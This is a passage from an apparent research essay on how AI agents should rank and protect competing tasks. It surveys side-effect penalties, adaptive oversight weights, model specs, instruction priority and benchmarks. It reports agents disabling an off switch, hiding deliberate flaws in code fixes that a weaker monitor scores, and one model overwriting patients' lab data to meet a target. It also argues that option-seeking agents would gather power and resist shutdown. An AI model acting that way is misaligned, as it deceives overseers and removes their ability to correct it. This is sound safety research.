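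All of these comparisons assume that the agent can safely do nothing. For a self-driving car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats would not count as a loss by comparison.

### What the penalties did in small worlds

Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five grid worlds, each with one tempting side effect. All the agents planned ahead with a perfect model of the world, except the one without a penalty, which learned by trial and error.

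| Test | Side effect to avoid | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

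Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it counted only losses, and the vase test because it compared the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their baseline and a penalty on absolute change. Results from their own method support this, since it failed the off-switch test when they made it count only losses, and the vase test when they gave it the older baseline. So the table mainly compares those two design choices, and provides little evidence about whether tracking states or goals is better.

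A version of their method that learned without a model of the world also failed the off-switch test. It looked only one step ahead, where the switch hardly mattered because the agent could still disable it on the next move.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in 2020. The agent took the sushi in every run without the filter, but with the filter it left the sushi alone and avoided the side effects in the vase and box tests. A reward for being able to return to the starting state failed whenever the task required something irreversible. The exact calculation ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation averaged about one side effect per run there, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

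The experiments used the highest $\beta$ at which the exact agents still earned the full reward on the assigned task. This setting protects future tasks only as far as doing so doesn't reduce the reward on the current one. The agents may have taken longer routes, but the assigned task didn't require speed.

### SafeLife: one auxiliary goal in a chaotic world

In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and a small disturbance can spread a long way. Wainwright and Eckersley turned the game into SafeLife, a test for learning agents. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing cells of certain colours, and the test scores side effects by how much the agent disturbs green cells, which don't count towards its reward.

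*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then trained on its real task with a penalty for changing that ability. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

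| Task | Side effects, relative to the agent without a penalty | Reward on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells, easy version | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Protecting the green cells therefore reduced reward on only one of the four tasks, but that doesn't mean such protection usually leaves reward intact. An extra penalty can't improve the reward of an agent that already follows the best plan for its task. The agents with the penalty scored higher because they learned faster, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide their learning. On the task where they lost reward, they also took about 780 steps per run instead of 472.

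The goal was also less random than it sounds, because the network had learned to summarise the scenes the agent saw. Replacing the goal with a purely random formula made the agent do worse on most tasks, although it still cut side effects by 48% in the world where cells appear at random. Using four or eight goals worked less well than using one, which surprised the researchers. The agent became more cautious as the final weight of the penalty rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and above 0.5 it stopped moving entirely.

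### Adjusting the penalty while the agent works

No formula so far determines the weight $\lambda$. Designers have tried several values and kept the one that worked best, which isn't possible for an agent in a new job. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight adjust itself. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores $q_i$ from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models, and compare each action with a cautious baseline action $a_0$. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

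$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

where $U$ is its own estimate of how good the action is. After each action it observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

The principal chooses $\alpha$, the acceptable average loss. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.3, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.285 and every safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, so the violation rate settles at about one in twenty.

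Overman and Bayati prove that for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has arranged, the average loss after $t+1$ actions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is the weight above which the agent always takes the baseline action. With a target of 0.05, a starting weight of 0 and $\bar\lambda = 3$, the bound after 300 actions is about 0.087. The proof requires that the baseline action never causes a loss and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the baseline.

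In one test, a coding agent proposed three fixes for each of 300 software problems, and a weaker model scored the proposals using ten calls. The most thorough fix often contained a deliberate flaw. Always taking the most thorough fix solved 29.0% of the problems but let a flawed fix through 55.0% of the time. Always taking the least thorough solved 12.0% and let no flawed fixes through. With a target of letting flawed fixes through 5% of the time, the method let them through 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems. With a target of 25%, it let them through 21.0% of the time and solved 19.7%. When the share of flawed fixes jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate at which the method let them through stayed within about two percentage points of the target.

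In text-based adventure games with moral choices, the loss in performance was smaller. An agent without constraints made avoidable violations 21.5% of the time and scored 54.0 on average. With a target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the average score was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the score was 39.5.

A company could count each lesser task that the agent needlessly destroys as a violation. This would limit how often that happens, but only on average over many tasks. Because the weight falls after every safe action, the agent takes more risks until something goes wrong, so it will tend to cause as many violations as the target allows. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, and a limit on the average doesn't protect a one-off migration. The agent also has to find out about its losses, and the company may not notice for months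 that the logs are gone. A delay of up to $D$ steps adds $D/(t+1)$ to the bound, which is small for a long-running agent and large for a short job.

### Options for the agent, or for the principal?

The main objection to this is that an agent with a general reason to keep options open has a reason to acquire power. Money, computing time and access to other systems increase what an agent can still do. It has fewer options when other people use those resources, and none after it is shut down. An agent that values its options for their own sake would therefore gather resources, stop others from using them and resist being switched off.

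Each step appears on a small scale in the experiments. The future-task agent without a filter took a customer's food because it might need the food later. Krakovna and colleagues expect similar interference with other people from an agent that maximises *empowerment*, a measure of how much control its actions give it over future states, though they also expect it to avoid irreversible side effects. In their 2018 off-switch test, agents that compared the world with what inaction would have produced and counted only losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for absolute change did not.

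The objection therefore applies more strongly to a reward for having options than to a penalty for changing them. Under attainable utility preservation, an action that doubled the agent's budget would increase the penalty, because the agent could then attain more value on nearly every auxiliary goal. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want. A large enough reward on the assigned task would still outweigh the penalty.

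Another weakness, whichever way the penalty counts changes, is that these formulas measure only what the *agent* could still do. If the agent keeps the only copy of the logs in storage that only it can open, the formulas don't penalize it, because it can still write the report. But the company can no longer get the report from anyone else. If the agent instead gives the company the only copy and gives up its own access, the formulas penalize it even though the company has lost nothing.

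A better rule would protect the principal's options on named tasks. The feasibility floor already protects only such tasks, and the agent gains nothing by stockpiling resources once the report is safe. Two changes would remove other reasons to seek power. First, the report's attainable value should be the best result the company could still get by any means, including its own staff or a different agent. Then, if the logs are in a shared folder, switching the agent off leaves the report feasible, and the agent has no reason to resist. Second, the floor should restrict only losses the agent itself causes, including those from starting the report too late. If an employee decides to delete the logs, the agent can point out that the report needs them, but it shouldn't lock the folder.

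A list of named tasks leaves out whatever nobody thought to name, and side-effect penalties were meant to fill that gap. In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues suggest a middle course, which is to train an agent on several ordinary factory jobs, such as handling vases, cleaning and making widgets, and then use those jobs as its auxiliary goals when it gets a more ambitious one. A company could similarly name a few routine jobs that depend on its old server, such as answering an auditor or rerunning last month's figures, and set a low floor for each. For anything still missing from the list, a small general penalty on irreversible changes would make the agent copy the logs when that means giving up one percentage point, without stopping the migration.

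## Writing the rule into an agent's instructions

A floor for the report has no effect unless the company puts it in the agent's instructions. Most people would write something shorter, such as "do both, but the migration matters more". That instruction fits all three plans in the server example, because each has the highest weighted sum at some weight on the report (task B) below the weight on the migration (task A). An agent can therefore follow the instruction and still destroy the logs, or accept a 10% risk to the company's records for the sake of the report.

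### What a full specification contains

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing model specs, the documents in which AI developers describe how their models should behave. A company writing instructions for one afternoon's work needs a much shorter document, but it still has to settle several points.

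| What to state | Server example | Risk if the company leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success on each task, and by when | All records on the new server by 18:00, report finished by 20:00 | The agent can't work out how long either task can wait |
| Whether finishing early has value | No value | The agent destroys the logs to save twenty minutes |
| The ranking | Migration first | The agent starts with whichever task it read first |
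| The largest loss allowed on the top task | Five percentage points in total | The agent gives up 39 points to save the report |
| A feasibility floor for each lesser task | A 50% chance for the report | The agent wipes the server at once |
| Which tasks the agent may drop, and when | The report, if its chance falls below 10% | The agent keeps making sacrifices for a hopeless task |
| When to ask | Before deleting anything that has no copy | The company hears about the loss afterwards |

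In plain language, the instructions might read:

> Move all our records to the new server by 18:00. There is no benefit in finishing earlier. Also write the report from the old server's logs by 20:00. The migration matters more. Until the report is done or I cancel it, don't take any step that leaves it with less than a 50% chance of success. To keep to this, you may lower the migration's chance by up to five percentage points in total. If that isn't enough, give the report the best chance you can within the five points. If its chance falls below 10%, drop it and tell me. Ask me before you delete anything that has no copy, and carry on with other work while you wait. If I haven't answered by 16:00, apply these limits without me.

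The central part of this is a constrained objective. If $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps and $a_t$ the action the agent takes there, the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi} V_A^{\pi}(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}_{B\mid A}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big] \ge 0.50, \quad V_A^{\pi}(s_0) \ge V_A^{*}(s_0) - 0.05.$$

The first constraint applies at every step until the report is done or the company cancels it. Wiping the server at once violates this constraint. Writing the report first violates the second constraint, because it gives a 0.90 chance of success on A, below the required 0.94. Only copying the logs satisfies both. If no plan satisfies both, the agent maximises $V_B^{\pi}(s_0)$ under the second constraint alone.

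An agent built on a language model can rarely estimate such probabilities to the nearest percentage point. So the company should also spell out the step it already knows it wants, which is to copy the logs and check the copy before wiping anything. The agent then needs the percentages mainly for situations nobody foresaw.

### Where the numbers come from

The company can state the floors and caps as numbers. These don't have to be exact, because many different values lead to the same plan. But people are bad at stating limits for situations they have never faced, and limits go out of date. A floor set on Monday for routine statistics may be far too low on Thursday for a report to a regulator.

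The agent could instead infer the numbers from past choices. Suppose the company's staff once gave up one point on a migration to gain eighty on a report, and another time refused to give up eight more points for another fifteen. A weight of 0.1, a slack of 0.05 and an uncapped floor of 0.50 all reproduce both decisions. But if copying the logs would cut the migration's chance to 0.60, an agent using the floor would copy them, while an agent using the weight or the slack would wipe the server. A hundred more decisions like the first two wouldn't help the agent choose between the rules. It needs examples where the rules lead to different choices, and the company may never have faced one.

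Past choices can also reflect mistakes. If the staff once wiped a server because they had forgotten about its logs, the agent may conclude that nobody values reports. An agent that trusts its own inferences too much may also stop listening to people. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning that OpenAI added to its guidelines for model behavior, which says a model should not be one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI wants the model to point out what a user may have overlooked, but not to treat a decision it predicts the user will make as one the user has already made.

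A third option is to change the ranking with the circumstances. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give the example of a car that puts pedestrian safety first in town, travel time first on the highway, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in a construction zone. Each of these contexts has its own strict ranking. When contexts overlap, a ranking of the contexts determines which one applies.

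Their algorithm first computes a plan for each context as if that context applied everywhere. It then combines the plans by taking the action for each state from the plan for that state's context. The combined plan may get stuck in a loop. Suppose the company ranks the migration first while the old server is running normally, and the report first when the server slows down. The migration slows the server, so the agent switches to the report. The server recovers, and the agent switches back. If the agent has to restart a task after every switch, it finishes neither.

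To catch such cases, the algorithm checks whether the goal is reachable from every state. If it isn't, the algorithm recomputes the plan for the lowest-ranked context involved, keeping the actions for higher-ranked contexts fixed. It replans for higher-ranked contexts as well only if the problem remains. Rustagi and colleagues prove that this finds a plan without such dead ends whenever one exists. But the check requires only a nonzero chance of reaching the goal, so a plan with a 1% chance passes. The check also covers only one goal, so a plan that always completes the migration could still make the report impossible. A company that uses contextual rankings therefore needs a floor for each lesser task.

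If nobody supplies the map from states to contexts, the agent can infer it from a few expert demonstrations. An error in the map is more serious than a slightly wrong weight because it replaces the whole ranking.

For a one-off job like the migration, stated limits seem best, since the company has few comparable choices to learn from. Past choices can still provide a first draft of those limits for the company to correct.

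### Commands given at different times

Principals seldom give all their instructions at once. Suppose the company assigns both tasks at 13:00, and at 14:00 a manager tells the agent to move the records to a different new server. The second message replaces the first only where they conflict, which is on the destination. The report remains a lesser task, with its floor, until the agent completes it or the company cancels it. Courts often treat statutes the same way, with a later law repealing an earlier one only where the two are inconsistent.

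One reason to follow the newer command is that the principal usually knows more by then, though the manager may have forgotten why a colleague chose the first server. A better reason is that the company has to be able to correct the agent. Nobody could do that if the agent always followed the oldest command, and if every command kept equal weight, an agent told on thirty mornings to keep the logs would ignore a single order to stop. A short delay doesn't prevent correction, so the agent can finish writing a file before it changes course.

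An agent that acted only on what the principal wants now would not work either, because every command is given before the agent acts on it. The agent also should not drop the report because it guesses that the company has lost interest.

Keeping the agent correctable is also a reason for the floor, because an agent that has wiped the logs can't obey if the company later decides the report matters more.

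Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises an earlier version of OpenAI's rules for instructions with equal authority. Explicit instructions come before implicit ones, and then later ones come before earlier ones. Under this order, a remark at 15:00 that everyone is busy with the migration doesn't cancel an explicit request for the report. Text from untrusted sources has the least authority, so the line "delete after migration" in a log file doesn't cancel the report either.

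A new command can also change the starting point for the cap on losses. If the different server is slower and lowers the best attainable chance of success on A from 0.99 to 0.95, the agent should measure its five-point cap from 0.95, because the company changed the task. If the agent's own delays caused the drop, it should keep measuring from 0.99.

### Whether to ask

As with waiting for news, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change the plan. Suppose the agent doesn't know how much the report matters. It thinks the weight on B is 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.26. Without asking, it copies the logs. If it learned the weight was 0.9, it would write the report first and gain 0.055 in the weighted sum. Asking is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.055 = 0.011, and the agent should ask only if the delay lowers the migration's chance of success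 by less than 1.1 points.

Now suppose that copying would cut the migration's chance to 0.60 and that no other plan saves the report. If the agent doesn't ask, it wipes the server. If the weight is really 0.9, copying would be better by 0.33, so asking is worth 0.066, six times as much. This is why the instructions above require the agent to ask only before it deletes something that has no copy.

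### Asking a busy person

Agents that ask questions also compete for the attention of whoever answers. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Each agent is missing one piece of information that its task requires. In each period, it can search existing records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also submit a question. The person is available with probability $a$ in each period and answers at most one question at a time. An agent withdraws its question if it finds the information before the person answers.

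Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain the information, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

Each search has a cost $c$, each answer a cost $\eta$ in the person's time, and each period of delay a cost $w$. An agent that has asked, and has nothing else to do while the person is away, should search again if

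$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c,$$

because a successful search saves the cost of the answer and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. Suppose that a period of delay and an answer each cost 1 and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the information, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The agent should then give up after five failures. When it should ask in the first place depends on the cost of interrupting the person. If that cost is at most 1.5, the agent should ask at once. If it is 8, the agent should first search three times without success.

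An agent with other useful work may have reason to ask sooner, because searching would take time from that work, but the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding one unit of other work makes the best agent ask immediately instead of searching first, and raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75. The server agent also has other work, since it can transfer records for hours before it needs to know whether it may wipe the logs. If the company has an even chance of answering in any half hour, a question sent at 13:00 has about a 98% chance of being answered by 16:00, compared with 50% for one sent at 15:30.

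The question a person should answer first depends on all the others. In another example, an urgent task needs an answer that is probably in the records, and a second, less urgent task needs one that probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should help with the urgent one first. If a third task needs an answer that only the person can give, the person should start with the second task, because the urgent task's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free to help with the third.

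Wang and colleagues propose a policy that calculates the extra cost of having each pair of tasks share one person, then adds up these costs to choose the next step. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It was 18% lower than the cost of always asking, most urgent task first, and 29% lower than the cost of searching once before asking. A policy that planned well for each task but ignored the others had a cost only about 1% higher than the pairwise policy's. That gap grew with the number of tasks, and with 48 tasks the pairwise policy's cost was 12% lower.

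They then had agents running the model gpt-6.1-sol carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver within a time limit nobody had told it. These were the average costs:

| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Ignoring other tasks | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
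| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The agents chose the right supplier every time, so the differences come entirely from when they searched and asked. When a person was always available, asking immediately was nearly as good as anything else, and requiring a search first was much worse. Coordination made a substantial difference only when the person was rarely available. Each row averages only ten groups, and the results varied widely depending on when the person was free.

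In this model, an agent never acts on a guess. A real agent can often take a cautious step instead of waiting. For example, copying the logs keeps both tasks possible however the company answers.

### What the developers' documents settle

A company's instructions add to the developer's own rules. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't address.

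The Spec combines ranking and weighing. Its *chain of command* ranks the sources of instructions: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. But no such ranking settles every conflict between the Spec's values. Mowshowitz points out that these conflicts are frequent, so the Spec is necessarily about trade-offs.

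However, authority is different from importance. If one manager assigns both the migration and the report, the two tasks have the same authority, so the chain of command is no reason to sacrifice either. The company has to add its own ranking and limits.

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes agents that fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their side effects in the real world. Mowshowitz reports with regret that the October revision changed the control of side effects from a root-level principle, which only OpenAI can set, to a user-level one, which a user can explicitly override. Allowing this override seems right for the logs, because the company owns them and may decide it can do without them. It is harder to defend when the damage falls on someone else, though the Spec's other rules on harm still apply. A new root-level rule requires the model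 to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that suspects the old server is part of an exercise should therefore still protect the logs.

The revised Spec also has the model check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. An example would be a manager who has forgotten about the report and orders the model to wipe the server.

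Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. An agent of good character may well realise that the company would regret losing its logs, but the company would still need to tell it how much risk to the migration is acceptable to keep them.

### Position, role or label

Even a complete specification works only if the agent follows it when another instruction conflicts with it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested what makes a model follow one instruction over another. A system prompt, for example, usually comes first, has a special role in the conversation and reads like a policy, and any of these could explain why a model obeys it. They kept the wording fixed and varied each instruction's place in the conversation, the role that carried it (such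 as system, user or tool result) and the label in front of it. Their 1,080 scenarios contained instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as instructions to write to different files. They ran 14 models with publicly available weights, most of them both with and without step-by-step thinking, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies with code.

Position strongly affected which of two conflicting instructions the replies followed. When both were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first. When they were in separate messages, 23% to 63% did.

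Putting a policy in the system message protected it less than developers might hope. When later lines conflicted with a policy that came first in the system message, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most cases when they acted at all. On tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model tested followed the policy more often when it was given as a labelled user message than when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

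Laddha and colleagues also gave the instructions priority numbers and told the models that lower numbers take priority. Thinking helped the Qwen models follow these numbers. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, obeyed them 73% of the time without thinking and 91% with it. But no model reached 95%, even with only two priority levels. The models also rarely mentioned that their instructions conflicted. A keyword search found signs of this in at most 3% of the replies to two conflicting lines.

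These were direct contradictions, whereas an agent can complete both the migration and the report if it copies the logs. The largest model had 122 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. Still, a company would be wise to put the whole rule in one message, with the most important instruction first and explicit priority numbers. It should repeat the report's floor whenever it sends new instructions about the migration, and tell the agent to report conflicts, since models seldom do so unprompted. It can also set the old server's permissions so that nobody can delete the logs until a verified copy exists, whichever instruction the agent follows.

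## Testing which rule an agent follows

A company that writes a floor into an agent's instructions still has to check whether the agent respects it. Watching one afternoon's work isn't enough. If the agent copies the logs before wiping the server, it may be using slack, weights or a floor, since all three led to that plan in the original example. If it wipes the server at once, it may be ranking the tasks strictly, or it may not have noticed that the report needs the logs. Researchers have tested agents on parts of this problem, and their results help in designing a test for the rest.

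### Several tasks, one budget

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models six problems at once and a single budget for solving them. They used 50 such sets each in mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. The budget limited how much text a model could produce or, if the model had tools, how many actions it could take, such as running a program. Each budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit.

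To find out what a model could have achieved, they also ran it on every problem alone, five times at each of several budget levels. This gives $p_i(b)$, the share of runs in which the model solved problem $i$ with budget $b$. Their *oracle* is a calculation that uses these results to divide the total budget $B$ in the best way:

$$\max_{b_1,\dots,b_6} \sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i(b_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{6} b_i \le B.$$

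A problem may also get none of the budget. The main results cover six models in 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and access to tools. The oracle outscored the model in 71 of them and tied in the other. Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 problems out of six. On programming problems with the smaller budget and no tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 1.38 problems per set, and the oracle solved 3.12. No model could count on matching the oracle, which uses information that a model doesn't have when it starts.

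In one run, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six programming problems and spent all ten on the third, which was in the easiest group. It wrote and rewrote a program, repaired a series of errors, and ended with a wrong solution. It never started the other five problems, so it scored 0 out of 6. When given one problem at a time, it had solved four of those five with two actions each, so eight actions could have earned four points.

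Wang and colleagues also tested a simple protective rule on three models. It required the agent to take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. With the smaller budget, the rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 and GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92. In mathematics, it lowered GLM-5.2's score from 4.48 to 4.04. The results probably differ because a test run of a program shows whether more work will help, while a first look at a mathematics problem often doesn't.

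Every problem was worth one point, so there was no top task, and the results can't show whether an agent follows a strict ranking or a weighted rule. But they show that an agent can fail to complete tasks it is able to do because it budgets badly. So an agent's neglect of the report doesn't prove that it ranked the report low.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench, in which new tasks arrive while the agent is working on others. When 20 tasks arrived over an hour on one machine, all five systems had success rates 13 to 23 percentage points lower than when they did each task alone. With ten tasks, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 had almost the same success rate when they did each task alone (74.9% and 74.3%), but on the shared machine GLM-5.3's rate fell to 53.9% and Kimi-K3's to 68.1%.

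The tasks in AOS-Bench had no deadlines, values or priorities, and the agents couldn't choose which one to take next. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent makes progress on several tasks, not which task it would sacrifice. Testing priorities with a single run could also be misleading. In three identical runs with 30 tasks, Kimi-K3 completed 30, 6 and 30. Someone who had seen only the second run might have concluded that it gives most of its tasks low priority.

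### Broken rules and collateral damage

In other benchmarks, the task conflicts with a rule instead of a second task. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes ODCV-Bench, which has 40 simulated workplaces where an agent can reach a target by breaking a rule. In one, the agent is supposed to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as probable errors and overwrote them.

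The latest version covers 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 intentionally broke a constraint in none of its 80 runs, GPT-5.5 in 21.2% of its runs, and Grok-4.20 in 62.8%. The constraints were meant to outrank the targets, so each intentional violation is evidence that the agent wasn't ranking them strictly in that order. It doesn't show what the agent was doing instead, because Li and colleagues didn't systematically vary how much the agent gained by breaking a constraint. An agent that weighs the constraint against the target can therefore look the same as one that ignores the constraint.

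*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) ranks an organisation's policies first, then the user's preferences, then the instructions for the task. Three web agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. The second figure fell from 18.2% for tasks with one policy to 7.1% for tasks with five or more. WebVoyager, the weakest agent, seldom got far enough for a policy to apply, so it seemed the most careful, completing 12.8% of tasks overall and 10.3% without breaking a policy. A test of priorities should therefore report how often the agent reached the decision, as well as what it decided.

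Collateral damage is closer to the server problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Its grading program compares every change an agent makes with a list of changes the user has authorised. Across 11 models, agents made at least one unauthorised change in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Most of these runs involved ambiguous requests that the agent should have asked about, such as a request to forward "the" email when two had the same subject. Without the ambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. According to the paper, AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use simulated apps, also checks for unexpected changes.

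However, a permitted action can still make a lesser task infeasible. Wiping the old server is part of the migration, so it would probably be on the list of authorised changes, and an agent could destroy the logs without a recorded violation. Copying the logs to a new folder might even count as a violation.

| Test | Models | What conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Chat, DeepSeek-V4-Reasoner, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, Hy-3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Equal tasks that share a budget |
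| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K3, GPT-5.6-sol | Equal tasks that share a machine |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, Llama-4-Maverick, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-27B, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok-4.20 | A target and a rule |
| Levy and colleagues | AgentWorkflowMemory, WorkArena-Legacy and WebVoyager, all using GPT-4o | A task and ranked policies |
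| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and its mini version, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen 3.5 Plus | A task and the limits of the user's permission |

In none of these tests does an agent have to give up part of one assigned task to keep a less important one possible.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko) used a design that would suit such a test. It studied whether agents take forbidden shortcuts, such as submitting a computing job from an account with extra privileges. Each of its seven tasks had eight variants, which differed in factors such as whether anyone was watching, how much was at stake and whether the shortcut was allowed. Most comparisons between variants changed a single factor. The ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs,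 or 5.1%. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

In the server example, the tester can offer the agent two of the original plans, wiping the server at once or copying the logs first. Copying the logs first lowers the chance of success on A, the migration, by 0.01 and raises the chance of success on B, the report, from 0 to 0.80. Each row of the table changes one feature of this choice. A weight of 0.1 means that B counts one-tenth as much as A.

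| Change | Strict ranking | Slack of 0.05 | Weight of 0.1 | Floor of 0.50, no cap | Floor of 0.50, cap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: copying lowers A by 0.01 | Wipe | Copy | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| Copying doesn't lower A | Copy | Copy | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| Copying lowers A by 0.06 | Wipe | Wipe | Copy | Copy | Wipe |
| Copying lowers A by 0.39 | Wipe | Wipe | Wipe | Copy | Wipe |
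| B is worth a tenth as much | Wipe | Copy | Wipe | Copy | Copy |
| A backup gives B a 0.60 chance even after a wipe | Wipe | Copy | Copy | Wipe | Wipe |
| Twenty small favours are added | Wipe, no favours | Copy, five favours | Copy, twenty favours | Copy, twenty favours | Copy, five favours |
| The company cancels B | Wipe | Wipe | Wipe | Wipe | Wipe |

Every pair of columns differs in at least one row. The backup distinguishes an agent with slack from one with a capped floor. Without it, the two agents make the same choices. With the backup, the report is already above its floor, so the agent with the capped floor has no reason to give up anything more. The agent with slack still copies, because copying raises B from 0.60 to 0.80 and the loss on A is within its limit.

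The favours are the ones from the earlier example. Each has a weight of 0.01 and causes a loss of 0.0075 on A, and the agent has to do them during the migration or not at all. The table assumes that these losses add up and that the company has set a floor of 0.50 for every favour too. After copying the logs, an agent with a limit of 0.05 has 0.04 left, which is enough for five favours. The weighted agent does all twenty, as before.

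Two of the rows are mainly checks. If an agent wipes the server even when copying doesn't lower A, it has overlooked the report or is ignoring it, rather than ranking the tasks strictly. If an agent still copies the logs after the company has cancelled the report, it may be generally reluctant to destroy things, like an agent with a side-effect penalty, or it may be ignoring the cancellation. The tester can check whether it goes on to write the report.

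The tester should run all the conditions twice. In the first set of runs, the tester tells the agent only that the migration matters more, to see what it does by default. In the second, the tester also gives the agent one of the rules in full, with its numbers, and scores it by the share of its choices that match that rule's column. An agent that always copies the logs may look prudent in the first set but fail the second when the company has told it to rank the tasks strictly.

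### Strict rankers and agents that trade off

The table uses particular values for slack and weight, but a tester doesn't know an agent's values beforehand. An agent with a slack of 0.10 would copy the logs at a loss of 0.06, just like the weighted agent in the table.

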